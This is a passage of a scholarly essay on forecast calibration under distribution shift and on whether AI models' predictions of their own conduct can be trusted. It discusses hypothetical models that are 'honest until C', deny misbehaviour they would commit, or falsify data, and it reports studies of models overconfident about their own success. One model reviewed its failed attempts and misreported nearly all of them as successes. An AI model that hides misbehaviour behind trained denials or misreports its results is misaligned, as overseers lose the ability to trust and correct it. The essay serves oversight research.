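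$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(a_b-c_b)^2}_{\text{calibration}}+\underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,a_b(1-a_b)}_{\text{refinement}} .$$

The refinement part of the Brier score is large when events that happen and events that don't are given the same forecast. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, and the difference is entirely due to refinement.

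Anyone who knows how often an event happens overall can be calibrated by always quoting that base rate, which contains no information about the particular case. Seidenfeld (1985) argues in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* that a forecaster judged on calibration over a short run has a reason to do this, because quoting a predictable frequency for a large class of cases is safer than using everything one knows about the case at hand. A developer who rewarded a model for calibration alone could teach it to quote base rates in the same way.

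### A calibrated model that misses a shift

Suppose 80% of the items in a test are routine, and a model gets 95% of them right. The other 20% are unusual, and it gets 70% of those right. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 90%. If the model gives every answer a confidence of 90%, it is perfectly calibrated.

In deployment, 40% of items are routine and 60% are unusual. The model is as accurate on each kind as before, but its overall accuracy is now 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 80%, while its stated confidence is still 90%.

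Compare a model that gives the same answers but attaches 95% to routine items and 70% to unusual ones:

| Stated confidence | ECE in testing | Brier score in testing | ECE in deployment | Brier score in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for everything | 0 | 0.090 | 10 points | 0.170 |
| 95% for routine items, 70% for unusual ones | 0 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.145 |

The two models look equally well calibrated in testing, and their Brier scores differ by only 0.01, yet only one becomes overconfident after release. Testers could have found the difference by checking calibration separately on unusual items, where the model that reports 90% confidence on every item is 20 points too confident. But they would have had to know beforehand which division of the items would matter.

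The more discerning model stays calibrated after this shift because only the mix of items changed. If its accuracy on unusual items had also fallen, from 70% to 50%, it would have been right 68% of the time with an average confidence of 80%.

A calibration record can't settle how large the risk of a rare disaster is. A developer might give each of 100 releases a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and never see one. The chance of seeing no catastrophes is 90% if the true risk is 0.1% per release, but it is still 37% if the true risk is ten times higher.

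### Dawid's theorem

What should forecasters think about their own calibration? In 1982 the statistician Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved a theorem about this that he found disturbing. The setting is as follows:

1. Each day a forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, knowing everything that has happened so far, including which earlier forecasts came true.
2. The forecaster is *coherent*, meaning that all these probabilities come from a single distribution Π that obeys the laws of probability.
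3. Someone picks out days on which to check the forecasts, such as those with a forecast near 30%, or those that follow a wet day. The choice can depend on anything known when the forecaster speaks, but not on the weather that follows.

Write p_k for the share of the chosen days up to day k on which it rained, and π_k for the average forecast on those days. The theorem says that if the chosen days never run out, then

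$$\Pi\,(p_k-\pi_k\to 0)=1 .$$

Coherent forecasters must be certain that they will turn out to be calibrated. If they expected rain on only 20% of the days they now give a 30% chance, they would have forecast 20% for those days instead. Each error therefore has an expected value of zero under the forecaster's own probabilities. Like winnings in a fair game, the errors average out toward zero over a long run of forecasts.

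Dawid thought this result destructive because forecasters are often miscalibrated. A coherent forecaster has to give that possibility a probability of zero, and no evidence can then raise it. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature and gives the next day's maximum a 50% chance of exceeding it. After many years, 80% of the maxima have been higher. A coherent forecaster must regard this as extraordinary luck, as if a fair coin had landed heads 80% of the time, and must still give the next maximum a 50% chance of being higher. Using the record to correct the forecasts would mean assigning two probabilities to the same event on the same information.

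Dawid preferred to give up coherence. He proposed that forecasters treat their own probabilities the way a hospital treats diagnostic software, using them while they seem to work and modifying or discarding them when they clearly don't. He admitted that this procedure isn't guaranteed to produce better forecasts.

In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but did not find it alarming. Coherence only requires beliefs to be consistent with one another. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day has coherent beliefs, but they will soon prove wrong. Kadane also pointed out that no finite record can contradict a claim about an infinite limit, and that nobody could have a distribution like Π, which would require deciding in advance how to respond to every possible future discovery.

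Kadane's defence makes the forecaster's certainty harmless by making it uninformative. Seidenfeld points out that every coherent forecaster is sure of being calibrated in the long run, so this certainty gives no reason to trust one over another. So a system's assurance that its probabilities are reliable is no evidence that they are. Two coherent systems could put the chance of the same act at 1% and 99%, and each would be completely confident in its own long-run calibration.

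### Sequences that defeat a forecaster

Dawid wondered whether some coherent forecaster might be calibrated whatever happened, which would justify the certainty. In 1985, Oakes showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no such forecaster exists. For any forecaster, we can imagine weather that depends on the forecasts in a way that makes every one of them wrong. For example, whenever the forecast is 30%, the true chance of rain could be 80%.

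Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* uses an even simpler case, in which it snows on every day when the forecast chance of snow is below 50% and on no other day. Unlike real weather, people do respond to forecasts. For example, an attacker who could see a security system's estimate of the risk could strike whenever the estimate was low.

Belot argues that such failures are the normal case, using a game in which two players take turns adding stretches of days to an endless weather record. The spoiler adds a day with snow whenever the forecast is below 50% and a day without snow otherwise, continuing until the forecasts on either the low-forecast or the high-forecast days are off by at least 25 percentage points on average. The other player can add any weather, but the spoiler can repeat this on every turn, so the forecaster never settles into calibration. Mathematicians call a set of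 sequences *meagre* if a spoiler can always keep the finished sequence out of it, and they call the sequences outside it typical. In this sense, every forecaster is miscalibrated on typical sequences. A coherent Bayesian is certain of becoming calibrated, even though this happens only on a meagre set of sequences.

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reply to a companion paper in which Belot uses the same standard to accuse Bayesians of immodesty, and they apply that standard to a fair coin. The set of sequences in which the share of heads settles at one half is also meagre, since a spoiler can always add a long enough run of heads. By this standard, it would be immodest to expect a fair coin to land heads about half the time. A stricter version, which they also find in Belot's argument, would require us to be certain that the share of heads will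 swing between 0% and 100% for ever.

I think this reply refutes the inference from "typical" to "to be expected". Topology describes how sequences are spread through the space of possibilities, but we can't use it to determine which of them will happen. The reply doesn't give forecasters a reason to expect calibration either. For that, they would need to know something about the process that produces the outcomes.

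Cisewski and colleagues suggest a different test of modesty: whether shared evidence would bring people who disagree together. They rely on a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If two people agree on which events have zero probability, both must be certain that their forecasts will converge as they see more of the same evidence. The condition fails if a developer gives no chance to the hypothesis that the assistant is "honest until C" and a critic gives it 1%, and the two will still disagree after ten million honest conversations.

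### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

Oakes's weather works because it can respond to the forecast. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, let the forecaster choose partly at random, for instance by tossing a coin between 30% and 60%, when the weather can't depend on how the coin lands. With this change the forecaster can be calibrated on any sequence whatever. Their later survey gives a proof that goes roughly like this:

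1. Treat forecasting as a game over a fixed number of days. Nature picks the weather, the forecaster picks a rule for making forecasts, and the forecaster's loss is the calibration part of the Brier score.
2. Suppose the forecaster knew the probabilities with which Nature chooses. The forecaster could work out the true chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest of a fixed list of values, and end up almost calibrated.
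3. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy that Nature could announce.
4. By the minimax theorem of game theory, the forecaster then has a single randomised strategy that does just as well against all of them, without any announcement.

Hart (2022) shows in *Calibrated Forecasts* that N³ rounds are enough to bring the calibration error down to 1/N. So 1,000 rounds are enough for an error of ten percentage points, and 8,000 for an error of five.

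A forecaster of this kind needs no knowledge of meteorology, only a list of past forecasts and their outcomes. More detailed checks don't reveal this ignorance. Foster and Vohra describe a scheme that stays calibrated even if we check it separately on every subset of days that a computer program could pick out. They also report a more general result by Alvaro Sandroni. If a test ends after a fixed number of rounds, and a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would very probably pass it, then some forecaster who knows nothing can pass it just as reliably. These forecasters guarantee that, at some point in the future, their forecasts will match the outcomes up to then, but the forecasts may still be useless for predicting what comes next.

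Testers can get round Sandroni's result and tell an expert from an ignorant forecaster by making the two compete on the same events, or by using what they already know about the process that produces those events. Lance Fortnow and Vohra also found a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on an ordinary computer. So the theorem means that good calibration can't rule out bluffing, but it doesn't mean that calibrated forecasters are usually bluffing.

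All of these schemes depend on feedback. Foster and Hart describe a simple way to use it, in which the forecaster replaces each forecast with how often the event happened in earlier cases given the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least its calibration component, whatever the outcomes are, and keeps any refinement the original forecasts had.

The developers of the model that attaches 90% to everything can correct that figure using results from deployment. If they start counting afresh at release, the corrected figure will usually be within about four points of the true 80% after 400 cases. If they keep 10,000 test results in the count, it will still be about 85% after 10,000 cases in deployment. Either way, users with unusual problems will see the same figure as everyone else, and the correction can begin only after people have received wrong answers and someone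 has discovered the errors.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* attaches a guarantee to a list of answers instead of a probability to a single one. Suppose a hospital wants a program to list possible diagnoses so that the right one is missing at most 10% of the time. The method has four steps:

1. Collect, say, 999 cases with known diagnoses that the program didn't see in training.
2. Give each a score for how badly the program did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right diagnosis.
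3. Find the 900th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis that would score 0.7 or less, which here means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%.

The right diagnosis is missing from the list only if the new patient's score is among the 100 largest of the 1,000. If the old cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance of a miss is at most 10%. This limit holds however bad the program is, though a bad program will produce long lists.

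The guarantee is an average over patients. With the same 80 to 20 mix of routine and unusual patients, it would still hold if the list contained the right diagnosis for 95% of routine patients and 70% of unusual ones. It also fails in the same way when the mix changes, since patients from a different distribution aren't exchangeable with the old cases. If the mix became 40 to 60, the list would miss the right diagnosis 20% of the time.

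*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives an upper bound on the error rate after a shift, which is the target rate plus the *total variation distance*. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to the same event. In the hospital, the share of unusual patients has risen by 40 percentage points, so if nothing else has changed, the bound is 10% + 40% = 50%. To use the bound, developers need a justified upper limit on the distance, and a small sample from deployment can't provide one unless they can assume something about the new distribution.

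A weighted version of the method uses the same importance weighting that developers use to correct test scores. Each unusual case counts 60/20 = 3 times, each routine case counts 40/80 = 0.5 times, and the new patient also gets a weight. The threshold becomes the score below which 90% of the total weight lies. If the weights are right, this restores the guarantee under covariate shift. Like the correction to test scores, it doesn't work for unseen kinds of patient or under conditional shift.

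*Adaptive conformal inference* drops the assumption about the shift and relies on feedback. Let α be the target error rate, and let α_t be the error rate that the method aims for in round t. Set err_t to 1 if the list in that round missed the right answer, and to 0 otherwise. After each round, the method makes the update

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the aim by 0.009, which makes the next list longer or leaves it the same. Each success raises it by 0.001. Nine successes cancel out one miss.

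Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T} .$$

The aim can't drift far below 0, because the method then lists every possible answer and can't miss. It also can't drift far above 1, because the list is then empty and always misses. The numerator therefore stays small, and the average error rate approaches the target for any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an adversary. If the aim starts at 0.1, the average error rate after T rounds is within 91/T of the target, which is about nine percentage points after 1,000 rounds and one after 10,000.

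This method also gets its calibration from feedback. Its 10% error rate does not by itself show that its lists are useful, because a method that listed every known disease nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time would also be wrong exactly 10% of the time. After a shift, the update rule lengthens the lists only once misses have been recorded, so it suits only errors that a hospital can tolerate and then correct.

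### Calibration under real shifts

In a large early study of calibration under shift, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared methods for estimating a classifier's uncertainty as the data moved away from its training data. They found that the usual remedy for overconfidence, adjusting the model's confidence after training with a simple formula fitted to held-out data, fell short under shift. Some methods that average over many models held up surprisingly well.

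More recent work explains why the simple correction fails. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested *temperature scaling* on models that classify satellite images. This method adjusts a single number to make a model more or less confident in all its predictions. The researchers fitted the number on clear images, so it contained no information about clouds. On heavily clouded images, one model's expected calibration error was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after. A different method roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, but made calibration on clear images about three times worse. More encouragingly, *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites findings by Wiles and colleagues that larger models with more pre-training tend to be better calibrated on unfamiliar data.

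Even a perfect calibration record may not carry over to data from another source. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes an extreme case, in models that detect chronic kidney disease. On test data from the original source, the models ranked patients perfectly and had a calibration error of 0.000 after a correction. On patients from another source, their rankings were about as good as chance and their calibration error was above 0.68. Their conformal lists, which had contained the right answer about as often as intended on the original data, now contained it only 21% to 25% of the time. Seven of the 24 measurements the models relied on were missing from the new data, so these results don't show how much performance usually drops.

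A developer about to release a new model needs to know whether forecasts that were calibrated on earlier models will also be calibrated on this one. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested a similar question with a forecaster, a separate program that reads the first steps of an AI agent's attempt at a programming task and predicts whether the agent will succeed. If the predicted probability of either success or failure is at least 95%, the developer can stop the run and save money.

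Cao used 4,989 recorded attempts by ten models at 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The forecaster trained on nine of the models and made predictions about the tenth, and Cao repeated this for each model in turn. Taken together, the predictions of success looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 96.6% when 94.6% came true. But for one model, GPT-5 mini, the forecaster was about 97% confident and right only 78% of the time. Predictions of failure were less well calibrated overall, with an average confidence of 96.1% when 85.4% came true.

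Some of this was label shift, since some models succeed more often than others. Cao corrected for it using each new model's true success rate, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. The overall gaps shrank to 1.7 points for success and 4.2 for failure, but the gap for GPT-5 mini was still 14.2 points. It persisted when Cao changed which other models the forecaster had trained on and which tasks it saw. A gap of about 11 points in predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 also persisted. Requiring more confidence before stopping a run didn't help with GPT-5 mini, where the gap was 11 points at a 90% threshold and 17 points at 97.5%.

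Cao then looked for the same two errors on TerminalBench, a different set of tasks, using a forecaster trained on other models' attempts at those tasks. The forecaster was never confident enough to predict success for GPT-5 mini, so Cao could not check those predictions for error. For Claude Opus 4.6 it made 45 predictions of failure, too few to distinguish the six-point gap from zero. Only one of the 29 models had a clearly large gap, and the forecaster was underconfident for that model.

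For most new models, then, the forecaster's confidence was roughly right, and a developer with no better information could reasonably start from it. But the forecaster was just as confident about a few models for which that confidence was badly wrong. Cao could identify those models only by comparing the predictions with the results of the new models' attempts.

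## What could justify a system's confidence about its own future conduct?

Cao's forecaster predicted what other models would do, but a model can also forecast its own conduct, as when a user asks whether it would falsify test results and it answers "I would not do that." In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company asks them to try to predict their own behaviour accurately. It also warns that training may have given them flawed values that they are unaware of.

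A system's prediction about its own conduct could rest on a record of its past behaviour, knowledge of how such systems are trained and act, access to its own internal states, or a decision that helps make the prediction true. A confident tone is not evidence for the prediction, because by Dawid's theorem every coherent forecaster is equally sure of its own long-run calibration.

### Past behaviour and similar systems

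Someone who says "I would never fiddle my expenses" can look back over twenty years of expense claims, but a chat assistant usually remembers nothing of its earlier conversations. If its developers gave it the logs, it would have the same evidence as they do, and like them it could not use that evidence to tell "honest" from "honest until C". The record supports a prediction about new conditions only if those conditions resemble the recorded ones in everything that affects the model's conduct, including its weights, instructions and tools.

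A model has also been trained on a great deal of text about language models, and could infer from it that systems trained the same way rarely falsify data. But most of that text concerns earlier models. The prediction also depends on similar systems acting alike under the new conditions, and the models that D'Amour and colleagues studied did not always do so. Anyone else with the same information could make the same forecast, so the model's own statement adds no evidence.

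*Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) reports that people typically believe they are more likely than their peers to act selflessly, kindly and generously. This could mean that they think too well of themselves or too badly of others. In studies described in *The Psychologist*, researchers asked people whether they and their peers would give to charity, cooperate with a partner in an experiment or vote in a coming election. People predicted their peers' behaviour more accurately than their own.

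These results are about people, not language models, but they suggest an experiment that would be easy to run. Researchers could ask a model what other models with the same training would do, ask it what it would do itself, and check which answer is closer to what it actually does.

### Access to internal states

We can tell that we are hungry without observing our own behaviour. Philosophers call this *privileged access*, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the hunger example to explain what researchers look for in language models. They want to know whether a model's report depends on internal states that outsiders can't observe, or only on evidence anyone could use.

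A model's correct report about itself isn't enough to justify its confidence about its future conduct. In one experiment, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a stricter test, in which a different model sees the same prompt and sentence and also guesses the first model's temperature. The model that wrote the sentence did no better than the other model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results from other kinds of test.

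Even if a model has privileged access to its own current states, that access may not help it predict its conduct. We know when we are hungry, but that doesn't tell us whether we would steal bread after a week without food. Being "honest until C" is a *disposition*, a tendency to act a certain way if particular circumstances arise, and it need not show up in any current state the model could report.

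A model might instead predict its conduct by working out how it would respond to the situation in the question. The same network would produce both the forecast and the conduct, which could give the model an advantage over other forecasters. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of self-modelling from introspection, which would involve explicit awareness of the model's own processing. A good forecast doesn't require that awareness, but the description must lead the network to respond as it would in the real situation. A model asked to suppose that it controls a power grid reads a short chat message, while a model that really controlled one would read thousands of measurements and commands. Relying on the model's answer therefore means assuming that it will hold across a distribution shift, from the question to the situation it describes.

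### Knowing what we will do by deciding it

If a friend asks whether we are coming to dinner on Friday, we usually decide and say "I'll be there," rather than estimate the probability from our past attendance. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, distinguishes such expressions of intention from estimates of the future by the reasons that justify them. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, illustrates this with a student who says "I am going to fail this exam." The student might give evidence for a prediction, such as "I've failed every other one in this class," or a reason to fail on purpose, such as "I really want to annoy my parents."

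Anscombe also imagines a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that if the shopper's list doesn't match the basket, he should change the basket, but if the detective's list doesn't match, the detective should change the list. The shopper's list expresses practical knowledge of what he is doing, while the detective's records what the detective has observed.

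Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, draws a related distinction between two kinds of questions about ourselves. We answer a *theoretical* question, such as "What was I about to do?", by discovering a state of mind we were already in, and a *deliberative* question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by making up our minds. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler can use the resolution as an excuse to ignore past relapses, or use them as an excuse to avoid responsibility for what happens tonight.

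A model could give a well-reasoned answer about its future conduct that is useless as a forecast. A user who asks "Would you deceive me?" wants a prediction. The model might instead consider whether it *should* deceive users, conclude that it shouldn't, and answer "no". That answer is a good forecast only if the model's conduct follows its conclusions about what it should do. People may also rely on what they think they should do when they predict that they will give to charity.

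### Promising when we may fail

In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler consider how someone making a decision should treat evidence of likely failure. Suppose we want to run a marathon. We have an 80% chance of getting a place through a lottery and, if we get one, an 80% chance of actually running. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both. But we can plan to run *if we get a place*, whereas planning to run *if we still feel like it* is not really deciding to run.

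Marušić and Schwenkler argue that because running is up to us, we can reasonably conclude, without adequate evidence, that we will run. They think we should use evidence of difficulty to plan, for instance by joining a training group, rather than to predict what we will do. Marušić defends a similar view of promises and resolutions in *Evidence and Agency* (2015). In the 3:AM interview *Evidence Agency and Bad Faith*, he adds that promising something difficult is very different from promising something we know to be impossible, which isn't up to us.

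*Promising to Try* (2015) sets out Marušić's objection to promising only to try. If trying includes resisting temptation, we are still promising against the evidence, and if it doesn't, we haven't committed ourselves to enough.

Other philosophers are less willing to exempt decisions from the usual demand for evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) quotes Paul Grice's complaint that such an exemption would make decision "a case of licensed wishful thinking". Gilbert Harman and David Velleman allow us to believe, without prior evidence, that we will do what we intend, as long as we know that our intention will be effective.

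A user deciding whether to rely on a model can largely set this dispute aside. Marušić and Schwenkler accept that a 20% chance of failure prevents us from *knowing* that we will run, just as a tendency to make slips can prevent us from knowing the answer to a long calculation, even if we got it right. The user, like the bookmaker, also needs to know how often such decisions lead to the promised conduct, whatever the model may be entitled to conclude by deciding.

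### Commitments that later instances may not remember

A commitment supports a prediction only if it lasts until the occasion arises and the agent recognises that it applies. It must also be strong enough to guide what the agent does, and the conduct must be up to the agent. People's commitments often don't last that long. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who intends to post some bills on the way to work but doesn't believe that they will, because they know how forgetful they are.

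Many AI systems are designed not to keep memories from one conversation to the next. Anthropic suggests that Claude's continuing commitment to safety may be "partly a matter of Claude's choice and self-interpretation" rather than an already settled fact. But it also notes that Claude can lack persistent memory and that many copies of it, or instances, can run at once. If one instance decides never to falsify data, that decision doesn't normally change the model's weights, and instances in other conversations don't learn of it.

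A commitment that a model makes in a conversation can affect its later replies there, because the model processes the earlier text each time it replies. Developers could extend that effect by saving the commitment to a memory that later instances read, or by training the model on it. They could then compare the model's conduct with and without this step. A prediction about its future conduct would rest on the results of that comparison rather than on the model's original decision to commit.

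Later instances may not need to remember the commitment if they would all make the same decision. If one instance refuses to falsify data because people will rely on it, another with the same weights may well reason the same way. The first decision is then only a sample of how the model decides, and doesn't make the prediction true in the way a shopper's decision can. It supports a forecast only if the new situation doesn't change the outcome. A later instance may be reading a persuasive message from an attacker, or be so deep in a task that it never considers whether it is falsifying anything. The system's confidence is therefore an ordinary prediction about the model rather than practical knowledge, and it needs evidence.

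### The common-cause objection

Developers train models both to behave well and to describe themselves as well behaved. A model's report about its conduct is therefore not independent evidence of that conduct, because training shaped both. Even if training fails to make a model behave well, it may still teach the model to deny that it misbehaves.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced a related kind of statement, models' denials of having feelings or consciousness, through the training of small open models. A standard formula for such denials appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in one collection of general text used in pre-training, but 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues used in post-training. After training on those dialogues, a model was about 200 times as likely to complete "As an AI language model, I don't have" with "feelings". The people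 who choose between a model's answers in later training can't see its internal states, so they would not notice if the denial were false. Šekrst calls treating such statements as independent evidence *evidential laundering*, and concludes that trained denials are no better evidence than trained affirmations.

Developers can check a model's forecasts of its own conduct against what it later does, and they could reward the model when the two match. They have no comparable way to check its reports of feelings.

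Without such a check, a denial may be worth very little. Suppose that 5% of a certain type of model would misbehave in some situation. When asked, 95% of those models deny it, and 99% of the rest say the same. Among 10,000 models, the results would be:

| Answer | Models that would misbehave | Models that would not | Chance of misbehaviour given this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I would not do that" | 475 | 9,405 | 4.8% |
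| "I might do that" | 25 | 95 | 20.8% |

By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\text{misbehaves}\mid\text{denies})=\frac{0.05\times0.95}{0.05\times0.95+0.95\times0.99}\approx0.048 .$$

The denial therefore lowers the probability of misbehaviour only from 5% to 4.8%. An admission is more informative, but only 120 of the 10,000 models make one. Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem, because its denials all come from the same training and the later ones may add almost nothing. If they were independent, a hundred denials would bring the probability below 0.1%.

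The denial is weak evidence because both groups of models give it at nearly the same rate. If only 10% of the misbehaving models gave a denial, it would lower the probability of misbehavior from 5% to about 0.5%.

### When a report can still carry information

A model's report about its future conduct can be informative even when the report and the conduct have a common cause. Falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings storms, so barometers are useful for forecasting. A model's report can be useful in the same way if it varies with the model's conduct, or with differences in conduct between models.

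Suppose a model would misbehave in 10 out of 100 situations. It correctly predicts this for 8 of the 10, and wrongly predicts misbehaviour in 5 of the other 90. In the 87 situations where it predicts good behaviour, it would misbehave in 2, or 2.3%, compared with 10% overall. The model's training may have shaped all these predictions, but they are still evidence about what it will do.

A test of whether reports carry such information would need several things:

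- **Variation in conduct.** If every model in the test behaves well, a model that has simply learned to deny everything will look perfectly accurate.
- **Facts that the model can't guess.** *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly set preferences. Models without this training could not guess the preferences from common sense.
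- **Separate conversations for reports and conduct.** Plunkett and colleagues did this too, so that the models could not infer their preferences from choices they had just made.
- **A comparison with outsiders.** To show that the model has privileged access, its forecasts must beat those of another model with the same outside information. A developer who only wants accurate forecasts can skip this.
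- **Different wordings of the question.** Šekrst requires the answer to stay the same even if the question presupposes the opposite. One model claimed to be conscious in 8% of its answers to direct questions, but in 76% of its answers to a prompt that told it to set aside its guidelines.
- **A change in conduct that researchers make themselves.** They can then see whether the report changes too, as it did for the models in *Looking Inward* (2024). They must not train the new report directly, or the result will show only that the training worked.

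Plunkett and colleagues' models may have passed by learning a fact about their preferences during training, rather than by monitoring how they made each choice. A model can use such a fact to predict its behavior as long as the fact remains true. But if new conditions change the model's behavior, the stored fact may stay the same, and the model will keep giving a report that is no longer accurate.

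A test meant to support a forecast about C should therefore include conditions as close to C as researchers can safely create. Researchers should compare the model's reports with its conduct in those conditions separately from other conditions, because a model that misbehaved in pursuit of its own goal might also have a reason to deny it. Its reports could then be accurate about minor faults and false about the most dangerous ones.

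## How accurate are models' predictions about themselves?

Models make predictions about their success ("I can fix this bug") and about their conduct ("I would not delete the failing test"). Researchers usually check both kinds by asking for the prediction in one conversation, observing what the model does in others, and comparing the two.

### Forecasts of success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, then had them try every task. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning, because a model that reasons first could solve the task before stating its confidence. Every model's predicted success rate was higher than its actual one. Most still did better than chance at giving higher probabilities to the tasks they went on to solve. More capable Claude models were less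 overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

A second experiment penalized overconfidence. A model was offered nine tasks, one at a time, and could see its earlier results throughout. It earned $1 for each accepted task it completed and lost $1 for each one it failed. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. A model that accepted every task would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per offer.

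After nine offers, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers and making money. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. The models that learned to make money did so mainly by turning down more work, and they got little better at telling which tasks they could do. All the models chose fairly rationally given the probabilities they stated, which suggests that those probabilities bear on what a model does.

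In a third experiment, models worked on 499 longer problems from SWE-bench Verified and re-estimated their chance of success after every action, such as reading code or running a test. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they would eventually solve, so at first they got better at telling successes from failures. But their confidence also rose gradually on problems they would fail, and by the later steps they were worse at telling the two apart than when they started. Most of the OpenAI models got better at this, although only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. A developer who wants to interrupt an agent when its confidence drops therefore can't assume that a rule that works for one model family will work for another.

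The newest models in that study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested three later models on terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to do things like configure a server or repair a code repository. One, GLM-5.2, is large, and the other two are small enough to run on a personal computer. Each model estimated its probability of success before taking any action. In this table, the expected success rate is the measured rate plus the average overconfidence that Suvarna and colleagues report.

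| Model | Easier tasks: solved | Easier tasks: expected | Harder tasks: solved | Harder tasks: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

The gaps between the models' expected and actual success rates range from 13 to 41 percentage points. On the easier tasks, the three models' actual rates span 31 points, but their expected rates span only 9. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B after further training on terminal tasks, which raised its success rate by 13 points while its expected rate fell by 3. On one of the harder tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

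The models' Brier scores on the easier tasks were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. Someone who used each model's average success rate as the prediction for every task would have scored no worse than 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24, beating all three models, though GLM-5.2 only narrowly.

Models don't necessarily judge their performance more accurately after finishing a task. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B estimated its chance of success at 18% and succeeded in one of 32 attempts. When it then reviewed those attempts, it judged that 31 had succeeded.

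### Training an agent to foresee its own failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to train the overconfidence away. The agent, built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, did simulated household chores, played text adventures and shopped in a simulated online store. At every step it stated its confidence c that it would complete the task in the end. With Y equal to 1 for eventual success and 0 for failure, part of its reward was

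$$1-(c-Y)^2 ,$$

which is 1 minus the Brier score of that forecast. An honest forecast earns the most on average. If the true chance of success is 30%, a stated confidence of 30% earns 0.79 on average and one of 90% earns 0.43.

Hathidara measured how well the agent's stated confidence ranked steps from successful attempts above steps from failed ones. The scale is the same one used for Chen and colleagues' forecasters, where guessing scores 0.5. Before training, the agent scored between 0.46 and 0.58. After training on recorded attempts, it scored 0.68 on chores, 0.72 on text adventures and 0.85 on shopping.

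But a predictor that used only the number of steps the agent had taken and the amount it had written scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. In two of the three settings, it predicted better than the agent's own confidence did. The agent's confidence did contain some additional information. After a statistical correction for those two quantities, it still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, whereas the untrained agent's confidence had been close to useless.

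A live version of the experiment compared several attempts at the same task. From the first step, the trained agent could often recognise tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell which of its attempts at a given task would fail. So it had mainly learned which tasks were hard for it, which a developer who records success rates by type of task may already know.

### Is the answer about the model that gives it?

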